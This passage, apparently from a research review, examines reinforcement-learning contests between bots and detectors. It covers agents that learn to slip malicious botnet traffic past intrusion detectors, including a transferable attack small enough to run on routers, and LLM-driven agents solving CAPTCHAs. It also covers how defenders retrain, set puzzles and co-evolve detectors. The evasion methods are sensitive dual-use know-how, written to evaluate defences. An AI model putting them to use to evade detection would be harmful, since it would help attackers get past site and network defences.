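- Online learning takes a random sample of the latest traffic.
- Active learning picks the cases the classifier is least sure about, with a probability near 0.5, and asks for their labels.
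- Continual learning combines cases the classifier finds very clear with cases it finds very unclear.
- Pseudo-labelling takes the classifier's most confident answers and treats them as correct.

The defending agent could use more than one method on the same batch. It received a reward of 10 if test accuracy passed a set threshold. Otherwise its reward was

−10 × (share of the training data used) + 50 × (gain in test accuracy).

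An update that used 5% of the data and raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, still below the threshold, would therefore earn −0.5 + 5 = 4.5. The formula gives higher rewards to small updates that meaningfully improve accuracy.

Rivas and colleagues report that the defending agent raised accuracy by 30% in two or three updates, each using 25 to 30 samples. A security team could check the total of 50 to 90 samples by hand. If a website could restore its detector's accuracy with as few samples, it could make an old bot useless soon after finding it.

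The choice of samples matters more when the opponent is trying to deceive the classifier. If an attack is disguised well enough, the classifier labels it harmless with high confidence. Pseudo-labelling would then add it to the training data as harmless traffic, and active learning would skip it because it selects samples the classifier is uncertain about. A random sample might include the attack, but that would help only if someone labelled it correctly. A website has the same labelling problem with bots it has already let through.

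### When the attacker trains again

Unlike Apruzzese and colleagues, Rivas and colleagues let their attacker respond to a retrained classifier. They divided the traffic into 120 batches and had the attacker and defender take turns updating their policies. During its turn, the attacker treated the current classifier as fixed and looked for changes that would evade it. However, the 30% gain measures what the defender recovered by updating. It does not measure how much of that gain survived the attacker's next turn.

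*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for Botnet Detection* (Randhawa, Aslam and colleagues, 2022) includes an attacker in the detector's training. Its system, RELEVAGAN, is a GAN whose discriminator also serves as the botnet detector. For each batch of data, the discriminator trains on real traffic and then on the generator's fakes. A reinforcement-learning agent then alters real botnet records until the discriminator classifies them as normal with more than 50% confidence. The discriminator immediately trains on the records that fooled it, and the generator trains last.

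The agent could alter 13 features, each by a small fixed amount. It kept what it had learned from one batch to the next, while the detector kept changing in response to its attacks. The number of successful evasions fell to zero over the first ten passes through the data, with none after the eighth pass on any of the three datasets and none after the third on one of them.

This is better evidence of resistance than a replay, because the agent could respond to each change. But a count of zero could mean either that the detector had closed every gap within the agent's reach or that the agent had stopped finding the gaps that remained. The agent had trained only on earlier versions of the detector, and what it learned from them may have been a poor starting point for the final one. Randhawa and colleagues could have told these explanations apart by freezing the finished detector and training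 several agents on it from scratch, but they did not report such a test.

Even testing a new agent with the same 13 actions would not fully answer the question, because an attacker who can alter another feature or make larger changes faces a different problem. Randhawa and colleagues note that adversarial training cannot guarantee a robust defence, since attackers can get around it.

The web experiment and the botnet experiments therefore do not contradict each other. Iliou's group trained the bots last and found that they adapted, while Apruzzese and colleagues trained the detector last and found that it had improved. Both results would be expected when the classifier and the attacker each react to the other's latest version. Later experiments have kept both sides training continuously.

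### The cost in accuracy on ordinary traffic

Apruzzese and colleagues also tested their hardened detectors on ordinary traffic and concluded that hardening did not degrade performance. This is close to true for random forests. On the CTU data, recall stayed at 99.3%, while precision fell from 99.1% to 98.4% or 98.5%, depending on which agent supplied the examples.

A small change in precision can mean a proportionally larger change in false alarms. The test data contained 20 harmless records for each malicious one. At that ratio, the average figures imply about 9 false alarms per 20,000 harmless records before hardening and up to 16 afterwards, which is still low but nearly twice as many.

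Hardening hurt the neural-network detectors more in one case. On CTU, hardening with the Sarsa agent's examples cut precision from 89.8% to 84.8%, which implies that false alarms rose from about 111 to 177 per 20,000 harmless records, though recall rose slightly. With the double Q-learning agent's examples, precision barely changed, but recall fell from 98.0% to 96.7%. These are averages over five botnets with very different results, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But they are large enough that a defender should check false alarms after each round of hardening, since small losses could add up.

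The other botnet studies give less information on this point. Randhawa and colleagues report that their detector's estimates for normal traffic approached the desired value sooner with the attacking agent than without it. But they averaged the estimates over all normal records, which can hide a small group that the detector gets badly wrong. They also found that training always took longer with the agent. In the study by Rivas and colleagues, the defending agent could observe the false positive rate, but its reward depended only on overall accuracy and the amount of data used, so it did not penalize false alarms beyond their effect on accuracy.

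Retraining might well produce more false positives on a website. The more closely a bot's learned behaviour resembles that of real visitors, the more real visitors the detector will flag when it learns to catch the bot.

### Evading a detector the agent has never met

An operator might also train a bot without using the target's verdicts at all. Apruzzese and colleagues trained all their agents against random forests, so the Wide and Deep results in the table above are for a type of detector the agents had never trained against. On the first attempt, before the detector had given any response, 20% to 72% of the altered records passed. On the BOTNET data, the agents did better on the first attempt against this unfamiliar detector than against the random forest they had trained on.

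The likely reason is that both detectors relied on similar evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues ranked each detector's features by importance, and the agents could change nearly all of the top five, directly or indirectly. An agent that learns to disguise the number of bytes can fool several classifiers if they all depend on that number.

In *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) built an attack that relies on this kind of transfer. The attacker collects network traffic, trains a substitute detector on it, and then trains an agent against the substitute. Once installed on an infected device, the agent changes malicious traffic without querying any detector.

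The researchers describe the training as a POMDP. The substitute detector judges traffic in both directions, but the agent sees only four properties of the traffic in one direction: the protocol, the destination port and the numbers of bytes and packets. It can add bytes, packets or delay. If the altered traffic fools the substitute, the reward is

R = 1 − (largest share of any allowance used)

and otherwise it is 0. An agent that evades detection with 30% of its allowance of extra bytes, 10% of its packets and 20% of its delay receives 0.7. It therefore learns to make small changes when small changes are enough.

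Domico and colleagues tested the agents on four datasets and four types of machine-learning model. The best average success rate across target detectors was 48.9%. In the hardest setting, where the attacker did not know the target's model and had trained on traffic from a different network, the agent succeeded up to 64% of the time against one detector. This figure is higher than the average because it is the best result on a single target, so it shows that learned evasion can transfer well, but not that it usually does.

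The trained agent needed 0.52 megabytes of memory and as little as 5.72 milliseconds to prepare an attack, so it could run on a cheap router. It produced almost ten times as many successful attacks per second as the next best method, which recalculates the changes for each connection.

There is at least one similar result for web bots. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a reCAPTCHA bot on one site and tested it on another, but both sites used the same company's detector.

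Transfer weakens a defence that depends on noticing the attacker's practice runs. An agent trained on a substitute detector doesn't practise on the target, so the target's owner has no failed attempts to learn from before the attack begins. But the agent also can't tell when the target changes, so if the owner catches some of its traffic and retrains the detector, the agent will keep using the same disguise until its operator notices. The operator can then retrain the substitute on similar examples and train a new agent against it, again without contacting the target.

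## How can a defender learn when to watch, challenge or block?

Retraining changes how a detector classifies visitors, but the site still has to decide what to do with each one. A classifier estimates only how likely a visitor is to be a bot. The best response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a ticket shop blocked every visitor with a 60% chance of being a bot, it would turn away two customers for every three bots. Showing those visitors a puzzle might be better.

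The site also has to choose when to respond. How long it can safely gather evidence depends on what the bot is doing. A ticket bot does little harm before it pays, but a bot that copies prices collects more of them with every page it loads.

A challenge gives the defender more evidence, because most people can solve it and many bots can't. It also takes people's time, and some will fail it or leave. A honeypot doesn't interrupt people, but it catches only bots that fail to avoid it.

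Researchers applied reinforcement learning to botnet detection before they applied it to choosing when to watch, challenge or block. Alauthman (2016), in *An efficient approach to online bot detection*, used it to improve a detector of peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected computers pass commands to one another instead of taking them from a central server. The detector used only the headers of network packets, so encrypting the packets' contents did not hide the evidence it needed. It had a detection rate of 98.3% and a false positive rate of 0.012%. But it only had to recognise infected computers from their traffic, whereas a website can also test a visitor.

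### A mock ticket shop

In *Designing CAPTCHA Systems with Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Defense*, Indukuri, Naseerkhan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose among several responses. They built a mock ticket shop where visitors picked a concert, chose a seat and checked out. The site recorded the mouse's position every 15 milliseconds, along with clicks, scrolling and the timing of key presses, but not what visitors typed.

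The software kept only every fifth mouse reading so that mouse movement would not overwhelm the other evidence. It then put all the events in order and divided them into windows of 30, each overlapping the previous one by half. An average session had about 18 windows.

For each window, the software calculated 26 features. Four gave the shares of mouse, click, key and scroll events, and four described the pointer's speed, acceleration and curvature. Others measured the gaps between events, the time between clicks, how long the visitor held down each key, and how much of the screen the pointer covered.

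The agent processed the windows in order with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from one step to the next. The agent's policy used this summary to choose among seven actions, while a second part estimated the expected reward, which PPO uses in its updates.

Before the final window, the agent could keep watching or deploy a honeypot, a form field that people could not see. It could use at most two honeypots per session. At the final window, it had to allow the visitor, block them or give them one of three puzzles. The easy puzzle was to turn an object upright, the medium one was to slide a jigsaw piece into place, and the hard one was to click moving objects in a set order before time ran out.

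The agent therefore could not choose when to act. It learned whether to use honeypots along the way and what to do at the end. Indukuri and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that early blocks tend to affect real people with unusual habits. The restriction suits a ticket shop, which can refuse the sale at checkout, but would not suit a site trying to stop a crawler from copying its pages.

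### What the rewards teach the agent

The agent learned from recorded sessions, and the simulation decided at random whether each visitor passed a puzzle. The assumed pass rates for easy, medium and hard puzzles were 95%, 85% and 70% for people, and 40%, 15% and 5% for bots.

A bot that failed a puzzle earned the agent 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, depending on the difficulty, while one that passed cost it 0.5. A person who passed cost it 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4 for the inconvenience, and a person who failed cost it 1. The average reward for giving a bot the hard puzzle is therefore

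0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.115

The same calculation for each final action gives these averages:

| Final action | Visitor is a person | Visitor is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Easy puzzle | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| Medium puzzle | −0.32 | +0.78 |
| Hard puzzle | −0.58 | +1.12 |
| Block | −1.50 | +0.70 |

Blocking is never the best choice, because the hard puzzle has a higher average reward for both people and bots. If p is the chance that the visitor is a bot, allowing the visitor earns 0.5 − 1.5p on average, and the hard puzzle earns about −0.58 + 1.7p. Comparing all five actions shows that the easy puzzle is never the best choice either, and that it is best to allow visitors when p is below about 32%, use the medium puzzle up to about 43%, and use the hard puzzle above that.

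The trained agents behaved much as expected from these figures. On an equal mix of people and bots, they allowed about half the sessions, gave the hard puzzle to nearly all the rest and almost never blocked anyone. Under an earlier reward scheme, which scored blocking a bot as highly as catching it with a puzzle, the PPO agent had blocked half the sessions. The researchers changed the rewards because a failed puzzle gives a site evidence it can check later.

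The penalty for watching is also very small, at 0.001 per window. Suppose a visitor has a 40% chance of being a bot. The medium puzzle then earns an average reward of about 0.12. If one more window showed for certain whether the visitor was a bot, the average would rise to about 0.75, because the agent could allow every person and give every bot the hard puzzle. Much weaker evidence would still justify a penalty of 0.001, so an agent that could act early would have little reason to. To teach an agent when to stop watching a password-testing bot, the penalty for each window would have to include the harm the bot could do in that time.

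The agent earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever a bot touched a honeypot. In the simulation, the simplest bots did this 85% of the time and the most advanced did it 5% of the time. The agent used at least one honeypot in 79% to 86% of sessions, depending on the version. But none of the 26 features records whether the visitor touched a honeypot, so it is unclear how the agent could use the result. Removing the bonus changed the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by no more than 0.006. The honeypots probably did little to help the agent recognise bots.

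### How well it caught bots

The researchers collected 204 human sessions and 439 bot sessions. Some bots were scripts that moved the pointer at constant speed, and others replayed human mouse paths with small random changes. The most advanced were agents that used a large language model (LLM), either Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, to look at each page and decide what to do next.

Some bots were too easy to spot. Selenium, for example, held each key for about 1 millisecond, compared with roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds for people. The researchers therefore made 2,628 altered copies of the bot sessions, with more human-like key presses, timing and mouse movement, so that an agent could not rely on such signs.

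They used 70% of the original sessions for training, 15% for checking progress and 15% for the final test. Altered copies stayed in the same group as their originals, so the agent never trained on a copy of a test session. They compared three training algorithms, with and without the altered copies, and trained each combination five times.

The best agent used Soft PPO, a version of PPO that automatically adjusts how much the agent experiments. Trained with the altered copies, it reached 97.7% accuracy, 100% precision and an F1 score of 97.6%. XGBoost, an ordinary supervised classifier that combines many small decision trees, did better. It classified each session from 39 features and reached 99.48% accuracy, with one error in 192 test sessions.

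This comparison is slightly unfair to the agent. The simulation let 5% of bots pass the hard puzzle and counted each pass as a missed bot, so an agent that recognised every bot and gave it the hard puzzle would have a recall of about 95%. Soft PPO's recall was 95.4%, so it had probably recognised nearly all the bots, and its recall mainly reflects the researchers' assumed 5% pass rate. XGBoost's recall would have fallen from 99.2% to about 94% if the bots it flagged had faced the same puzzle.

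The change in rewards had a similar effect. In their April 2026 preprint, Indukuri and colleagues reported 98.8% accuracy for the best agent under one set of rewards and 96.4% under the revised set, which favoured puzzles over blocks. On an equal mix of people and bots, letting 5% of recognised bots through would lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, almost exactly the 2.4-point difference between the two results.

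The 100% precision is less certain than it looks, because the final test included only 31 human sessions. Even with no errors in those sessions, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 9%, at the same confidence level as before. The researchers also split the data by session rather than by person, so the agent may have trained on other sessions from the people in the test.

They did check this for two people, each time training a PPO agent on data that left out one person's sessions, then testing it on those sessions. It let the first person through 97.9% of the time and the second 95.6%, compared with 99.7% and 100% when it had trained on their sessions. At those error rates of 2.1% and 4.4%, the example site with 980,000 human sessions and 20,000 bot sessions would wrongly stop about 21,000 or 43,000 human sessions. With the PPO agent's recall of 93.6%, precision would be about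 48% or 30%.

All the human participants came from a small university group using desktop computers, and none used assistive technology. Someone who navigates by voice or with a screen reader may produce little or no mouse movement, and the study did not test how the agent would treat them.

### Does the agent do more than a classifier?

Indukuri and colleagues train an agent to detect bots and respond to them at the same time, using rewards that include explicit penalties for different mistakes. They argue that this matters more than accuracy, because even an excellent classifier produces only a score, and a site still needs a rule for turning scores into responses.

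A site could get much the same result from a classifier and the thresholds worked out above. If XGBoost's scores were reliable probabilities, the site could allow visitors who score below 32%, give the medium puzzle to those between 32% and 43%, and give the hard puzzle to those above 43%. XGBoost needs the whole session, but so does the agent, which acts only at the final window. XGBoost scores a session in less than a millisecond, so a shop could run it at checkout.

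The researchers did not report testing this combination. They compared their agents with seven fixed rules. The most accurate rule, which gave everyone the hard puzzle, reached 81.4% accuracy. That is a weak baseline because the simulation assumed that 30% of people fail the hard puzzle.

They also wanted to reduce the inconvenience to real visitors and planned to measure how often people received a puzzle, but the paper gives no separate figure for this. The other results suggest that people rarely received one, since the agents allowed about half of an equal mix of people and bots, and the best agent had no false positives. But the paper doesn't compare the agents with XGBoost and a simple threshold, so it provides no evidence that reinforcement learning reduced the inconvenience.

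The agent's memory helped a little. When the researchers gave a PPO agent only one randomly chosen window from each session, its F1 score fell from 96.7% to 94.5%. Most of the bots in this collection were recognisable from a short sample of their behaviour, so watching them for longer added little.

The agents' lead over XGBoost on LLM bots could easily be chance, though Indukuri and colleagues see it as their strongest evidence. The agents caught 95% of these bots, and XGBoost caught 94.4%, or all but one of 18 sessions. The agents' 95% also matches the simulation's assumption that 95% of bots would fail the hard puzzle.

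But the PPO agent did worse than XGBoost at catching LLM bots when neither had trained on them. When the researchers left these bots out of its training, the PPO agent's recall on them fell from 91.7% to 52.8%, while XGBoost still caught 80% to 86%. Leaving out the simplest bots made almost no difference to the PPO agent, but leaving out the bots that replayed human mouse paths lowered its recall on them from 94.3% to 87.4%.

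After training on the altered copies, XGBoost's detection of unfamiliar LLM bots fell from 85.5% to 80.4%. The researchers suggest that these disguised versions of simple bots shifted the model's boundary between bots and people, so it missed more of the LLM bots. The drop is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, training on one kind of disguise can make a detector weaker against another.

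Reinforcement learning should be most useful when a defender's action affects what the visitor does next. In this experiment the sessions were recordings, so a honeypot or a longer wait could not change anyone's behaviour. No bot learned from the agent's decisions either, and Indukuri and colleagues leave that for future work. They designed a way to update the agent after each visit, once the site has confirmed whether the visitor was a bot, but report no results from it. The method would need reliable labels, which a live site often lacks.

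### Puzzles that adjust their difficulty

The ticket-shop agent depends on puzzles that bots usually fail. When the researchers raised the bots' assumed pass rate on the hard puzzle from 5% to 15%, accuracy fell to between 91.5% and 93%. If bots passed more than about 29% of the time, blocking a known bot would earn more reward than giving it the puzzle.

In *Aura-CAPTCHA*, Chandra, Manhas and colleagues (2025) tested a different puzzle against an LLM agent. Their system generates new images and spoken instructions for each visitor, so attackers cannot collect a fixed set of puzzles to train on. It adjusts the difficulty using a basic form of Q-learning, which some of the botnet agents also use.

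In Aura-CAPTCHA, the situation includes the visitor's recent success rate, the variation in their response times and a suspicion score. The actions are difficulty levels. The reward is 1 for a correct answer within the time limit, −1 for a wrong or late answer and 0 for an ambiguous one. After each answer, the system updates its estimate of the chosen level's long-term reward as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best next estimate − old estimate)

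where α sets the size of the update and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old estimate for an easy puzzle is 0.4, the best next estimate is 0.5, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.505, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.305.

This reward is flawed because the system earns 1 whether a person or a bot solves the puzzle. An agent trained only on this reward would learn to give everyone, including bots, puzzles they can solve. Chandra and colleagues say that the system makes puzzles harder for visitors with bot-like timing, but the reward they describe would not teach it to do this.

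In a study with 500 participants, people solved the puzzles on their first attempt 92.8% of the time and took 5.6 seconds on average. An image-recognition network got past 18.4% of the puzzles, a more modern object detector 31.2%, and an agent using GPT-4o to control a browser 58.6%. The researchers acknowledge that their system is still vulnerable to such agents, and say that nobody can claim a visual puzzle resists them unless it is combined with other evidence, such as behaviour or checks on the device.

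If attempts were independent, an agent with a 58.6% success rate would pass within two attempts about 83% of the time. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The study also did not compare adaptive puzzles with the same puzzles at a fixed difficulty, so the older attacks may have had lower success rates because of the newly generated images rather than reinforcement learning.

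Aura-CAPTCHA's puzzles differ from those in the ticket shop, so its 58.6% cannot simply replace the 5%. If LLM bots did pass the shop's hard puzzle 58.6% of the time, though, an agent that recognised every bot and gave each one the puzzle would stop only 41% of them. The average reward for giving a known bot the puzzle would fall from 1.12 to 0.20, well below the 0.70 for blocking it. An agent trained on the 5% pass rate would keep using puzzles until someone retrained it.

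### Moving the page to expose replayed visits

A site can also gather evidence by changing the page instead of giving visitors a puzzle. Sadeghpour developed this idea in her thesis, *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced 'Session-Replay' Web Bots*, after several rounds of building bots and detectors by hand. She did not use reinforcement learning, but a learned policy could include page changes among its actions.

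Her first bot replayed a recorded human visit exactly. People never repeat a mouse path perfectly, even when they do the same task on the same page, so her detector looked for sessions that were nearly identical. It caught this bot with 100% precision. She then built a bot that varied each replay with smooth random curves, so no two sessions matched and it evaded the detector.

In response, she trained an LSTM classifier directly on human sessions and varied replays. It reached 93% accuracy, missing 2.5% of bot sessions and wrongly flagging 9% of human ones. These figures may overstate its performance, because all the replays came from ten recorded visits. Replays of the same recording probably appeared in both the training and test data, which would have made the test ones easier to recognise.

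Her next defence was a moving target, a system that keeps changing so that an attacker cannot rely on what they learned earlier. Each time the page loaded, the site shifted some visible elements by up to 2% of the screen's width and 5% of its height. A person would adjust to the new positions, so their repeated visits would vary more, while a bot replaying an old path would produce suspiciously similar sessions. If the bot's operator added more random variation, the pointer would be more likely to miss a button.

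Sadeghpour tested the first part of this argument with ten people. She measured the distance between the mouse paths from each person's repeated visits, using a method that allows for differences in speed. As she had predicted, people's paths varied more on the moving page, where the average distance between a person's two most similar paths was 11.51, compared with 6.16 on the fixed page.

Detection did not improve, however. Sadeghpour collected new sessions from 100 paid online participants on the moving page, added varied replays of her own visits, and trained the same type of classifier on the combined data. Its accuracy was 86%, compared with 93% on the fixed page. It missed 12.3% of the bot sessions and wrongly flagged 16% of the human ones. She suggests that moving the page made human behaviour noisier, so it was harder for the classifier to learn to tell people from bots.

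The two accuracy figures come from different collections of sessions, so the moving page may not explain the whole drop. The defence's main advantage may be that replays miss their button and fail to complete the task, but the test measured only how often the classifier recognised a replay.

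## What happens when bot and detector learn at the same time?

A small game shows why two learners may never settle on fixed strategies. On each visit, a bot can fake either human timing or human navigation (the order in which a person opens pages). The detector can check only one, because every check takes time and flags some people by mistake. The table gives made-up probabilities that the bot evades detection.

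| | Detector checks timing | Detector checks navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Bot fakes timing | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Bot fakes navigation | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose the detector checks timing. The bot's best response (the choice that does best against a fixed choice by the other side) is to fake timing, which lets it evade detection 90% of the time. The detector's best response is then to check navigation instead, which cuts evasion to 20%. The bot switches to faking navigation and evades detection 60% of the time, so the detector goes back to checking timing, which cuts evasion to 10%. The bot then returns to faking timing, and the cycle repeats.

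The average evasion rate depends on which side adapts faster. If the bot adapts at once and the detector changes only occasionally, the bot is nearly always faking whatever the detector checks. If the detector spends equal time on each check, evasion averages (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. If the detector adapts at once and the bot changes only occasionally, the average is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. If they alternate at an even pace, they spend equal time in all four cells, and the average is 0.45. An experimenter could get any of these results from the same bot and detector by changing the update schedule.

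### Checking at random

The detector can avoid the cycle by choosing its check at random. If it checks timing with probability q, the bot evades detection with probability 0.2 + 0.7q when it fakes timing and 0.6 − 0.5q when it fakes navigation. Both probabilities are 0.433 when q is one third, so the bot can't do better than that whatever it fakes. If the detector always checked navigation, the bot could evade it 60% of the time. The bot can also choose at random. If it fakes timing with probability 5/12 and navigation otherwise, it evades detection at least 43.3% of the time, whatever the detector checks.

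Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a pair of mixes exists whenever two players have directly opposed interests and a finite number of choices. *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) proposes using the theorem to strengthen the defences of deep-learning models.

Random checking works only if the bot must choose what to fake before it knows which check it faces. If it could find out first, it would always fake the right thing and evade detection 70% of the time. The detector also has to know the four probabilities to work out how often to use each check. On a real site neither side knows these probabilities, so both have to learn from experience.

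Learning doesn't necessarily lead to the mix. Suppose both sides use policy gradients, the bot fakes timing with probability p, and p and q both start at 0.5. The slope of the evasion rate with respect to p is 1.2q − 0.4, or 0.2 here, so the bot raises p. The slope with respect to q is 1.2p − 0.5, or 0.1, so the detector lowers q. With a step size of 0.1, p rises to 0.52 and q falls to 0.49. The bot keeps raising p until q drops below one third and then reverses, and the detector reverses once p drops below five twelfths. With small steps, the two probabilities circle the mix without reaching it. Evasion averages about 0.433 over a full circle, but if the detector stopped learning partway round, a bot could do better by training against the frozen version.

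A detector that trains only on the bot's latest behaviour can keep relearning the same strategies forever, losing each time the bot switches. A simple alternative is to train the detector on every strategy the bot has used so far, with equal weight, and to reward it for being unpredictable. The bot then gains less by returning to an old trick, because that trick is still in the training data.

### Each side as part of the other's environment

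Some of the researchers who trained a bot on reCAPTCHA's live score later developed a general framework for contests between attacker and defender, the Adversarial Markov Game (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023, *The Adaptive Arms Race*). The two sides take turns, and each has its own actions, observations and reward. The attacker sees the defender's answers but not the rules that produce them. The defender receives queries without knowing who sent them. Ordinary users also send queries, which the framework treats as chance events.

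Each side's policy is part of the other's environment. If the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary POMDP and can use reinforcement learning to look for a best response. The same is true for the defender if the attacker's policy is fixed. When both policies keep changing, the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested the framework on image classifiers and left bot detection for future work. Their attacker submits a picture and receives only a label, much as a bot receives only a page or a block. To get a chosen picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example, the attacker starts with a picture that already gets that label and changes it step by step to look like the dog, while keeping the label "cat". One of the attacks they used, HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), finds a picture whose label is about to change, submits many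 slight variations of it to work out which direction to move in, and then jumps that way.

They argue that a defence against this kind of attack must sometimes give an answer other than the classifier's best guess, because an attacker can use truthful answers to work out exactly what to try next. They also argue that it needs a memory of earlier queries, because the same picture might come from an attacker or an ordinary user, and a system that looks at each picture in isolation must answer both in the same way.

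The paper proves that both are necessary against HSJA, but the proof assumes that the attack succeeds if it gets truthful answers. HSJA's convergence theorem guarantees only that the attack will converge with truthful answers, not that the final image will be close enough to the original to count as a success. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, HSJA with truthful answers succeeded 73% of the time against an undefended classifier and 30% against one hardened by adversarial training, with up to 5,000 queries per attempt.

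The paper also proves that active defences, which control how the system answers, make HSJA and one other attack less effective if the attack doesn't adapt. A further proof shows how an attacker can estimate a policy gradient from the defender's accept-or-reject decisions alone. This proof applies well beyond images because it uses only the standard policy gradient theorem. The paper then claims that following the gradient leads to the optimal evasive policy, but a neural network can get stuck at a policy that is only better than similar ones. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that their conclusions hold in any domain. The shorter *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the same ideas as three claims and a postulate, without formal proofs.

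A bot that is blocked immediately can learn that its visit failed. A site could instead show a suspected price-copying bot an ordinary-looking page with old prices, so the bot would receive a reward for a failed visit. But a person mistaken for a bot would also see the old prices, with no sign that anything was wrong.

### When both sides train

For the experiments, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence that stores queries it has classified as attacks. A neural network measures how similar each new picture is to the most recent of these. If they are similar enough, the system returns the second most likely label instead of the most likely one. The researchers set the similarity limit by hand in the fixed version, while a PPO agent adjusts it for each query in the learning version. The defence doesn't use accounts or IP addresses, so an attacker can't escape it by changing either.

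The attacking agent adjusted the settings of either HSJA or BAGS, an attack that searches more randomly. In the last four rows of the table below, the agent could also rotate, crop or brighten its pictures to make them look less alike to the defence. The figures are success rates in 100 test attempts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

| Attack | Defence | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
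| Standard settings | None | 100% | 5% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed | 7% | 0% |
| Learning | Fixed | 85% | 93% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning (best result for attack) | Learning | 23% | 5% |
| Learning (best result for defence) | Learning | 1% | 0% |

The fixed defence looked almost perfect until the attacker began to learn. Even an undefended classifier looked safe against BAGS with its standard settings, but BAGS succeeded every time once an agent had tuned it. A low evasion rate may therefore mean only that the tester used a weak attack.

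As in the toy game, the result depended heavily on which side had trained last. BAGS succeeded 30% of the time after learning to attack a frozen defence, but never after the defence had trained against it. When both learned together, the results varied from run to run, so the researchers reported the best for each side. HSJA succeeded 1% of the time in the defence's best run and 23% in its own. On the handwritten digits, HSJA's best success rate against a learning defence was 36%.

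Tsingenopoulos and colleagues report that success rates rose and fell over successive rounds, then levelled off, which they take as a sign of equilibrium. But the two agents may only have stopped finding improvements. A different attack could also disrupt the equilibrium. The HSJA version of OARS, an existing attack that adapts to a defence's rejections, succeeded 50% of the time against the trained defence. Retraining the defence against OARS cut this to 5%.

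The effect on ordinary users was small, but half of all queries during training were attacks, a far higher share than most websites would expect. When the researchers removed the attacks without retraining the defence, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by as much as 1.1 percentage points, from 91.6% to 90.5%.

### Training against a population of past opponents

A defender that trains only against the current attacker may forget how to stop earlier ones. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) addressed this by keeping old opponents in training. They studied information operations, which are covert campaigns to influence public opinion, using 20 state-backed examples that Twitter had identified and archived.

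The social accounts in these campaigns build up public histories of posts over months or years, and they depend on other people noticing them. A crawler's visit, by contrast, may last seconds, and a site can inspect its browser and network connection. Some of the accounts in the archive may also have had human operators, so this is not strictly bot detection. But the detector still has to decide how long to watch an account before acting.

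Tian and Rizoiu trained simulated posting agents to choose the emotion of the next post, whether to write something new or retweet, and how long to wait. A separate text model then wrote the post. The detector read each account's history one post at a time and could wait, flag the account or pass it as genuine. It earned 1 for a correct decision, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for missing an operation, with a small penalty for waiting. If the detector had to decide immediately, it would maximise its expected reward by flagging any account with more than a 40% chance of belonging to an operation.

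The agents had three starting points. The first copied the behaviour of real campaigns, the second was a copy tuned to attract reactions, and the third was a copy trained to evade a separate, fixed detector. The researchers trained agents from each starting point to seek evasion, engagement or both, which made nine games. A tenth game kept the agent fixed as a control.

Within each game, the agent and detector took turns updating with PPO. The agent sometimes played against an earlier version of the detector, and the detector sometimes trained on posts from an earlier version of the agent. Tian and Rizoiu then tested the ten resulting agents against all ten detectors and ranked them by how often they escaped detection. They then trained a new detector on the whole population, starting with the agent that was easiest to detect. They added the next agent once the detector performed well enough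 or had spent a set time on the current group. At each stage, the detector trained most against the agents it missed most often.

The final detector missed 15% of the adaptive agents, compared with 43% for one trained only on 12 archived campaigns. False alarms also fell, from 12% to 10%. When the researchers introduced the same agents in random order, the detector missed 22%, so most of the improvement came from the variety of agents and the rest from their order.

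The detector had trained against these same agents, so the 15% doesn't show how well it would perform against an attacker that adapts again. Tian and Rizoiu tested this separately by freezing each detector and using 100 rounds of PPO updates to train new agents to evade it. The ranges in the table cover the three starting points.

| Detector's training | Missed before new agents trained | Missed after new agents trained |
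|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 28–46% | 52–81% |
| Games with one type of agent | 19–33% | 31–64% |
| All agents, random order | 17–22% | 26–37% |
| All agents, easy to hard | 12–16% | 18–23% |

Here the attacker adapts after the detector has been trained, a test missing from most of the botnet studies. A detector trained against one type of agent missed 31% of new agents that began with the same training as its old opponents, but 64% of those that began as plain copies of real campaigns. Training the detector against the whole population of agents helped in every case. Still, the new agents could change only the emotion, type and timing of their posts, and a longer attack might have raised the miss rates further.

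The detector also did better on real accounts. On campaigns by actors it had never encountered, its F1 score, averaged over operation accounts and ordinary ones, was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the detector trained only on archives. This is good evidence that training against simulated opponents helped it detect real campaigns, though the real operators weren't adapting to this detector. The best published rival scored 0.79, but scores vary too much between training runs to tell which of the two is better.

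In another test, the biggest gain came on accounts that Twitter had linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. With each detector set to flag 10% of ordinary accounts, recall on the GRU accounts rose from 42% to 73%. On the much larger 2018 archive from Russia's Internet Research Agency, it rose only from 90% to 94%. But a 10% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking visitors to a busy site.

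### When the bot has a job to do

Agents that sought only engagement tended to become easier to catch. The most successful of them learned to retweet emotional posts about once a minute, while the copies of real campaigns waited about ten minutes. The fixed detector had already learned from the archives to recognise fast, emotional retweeting. During engagement-only training, the detector's performance score rose from 0.73 to 0.92.

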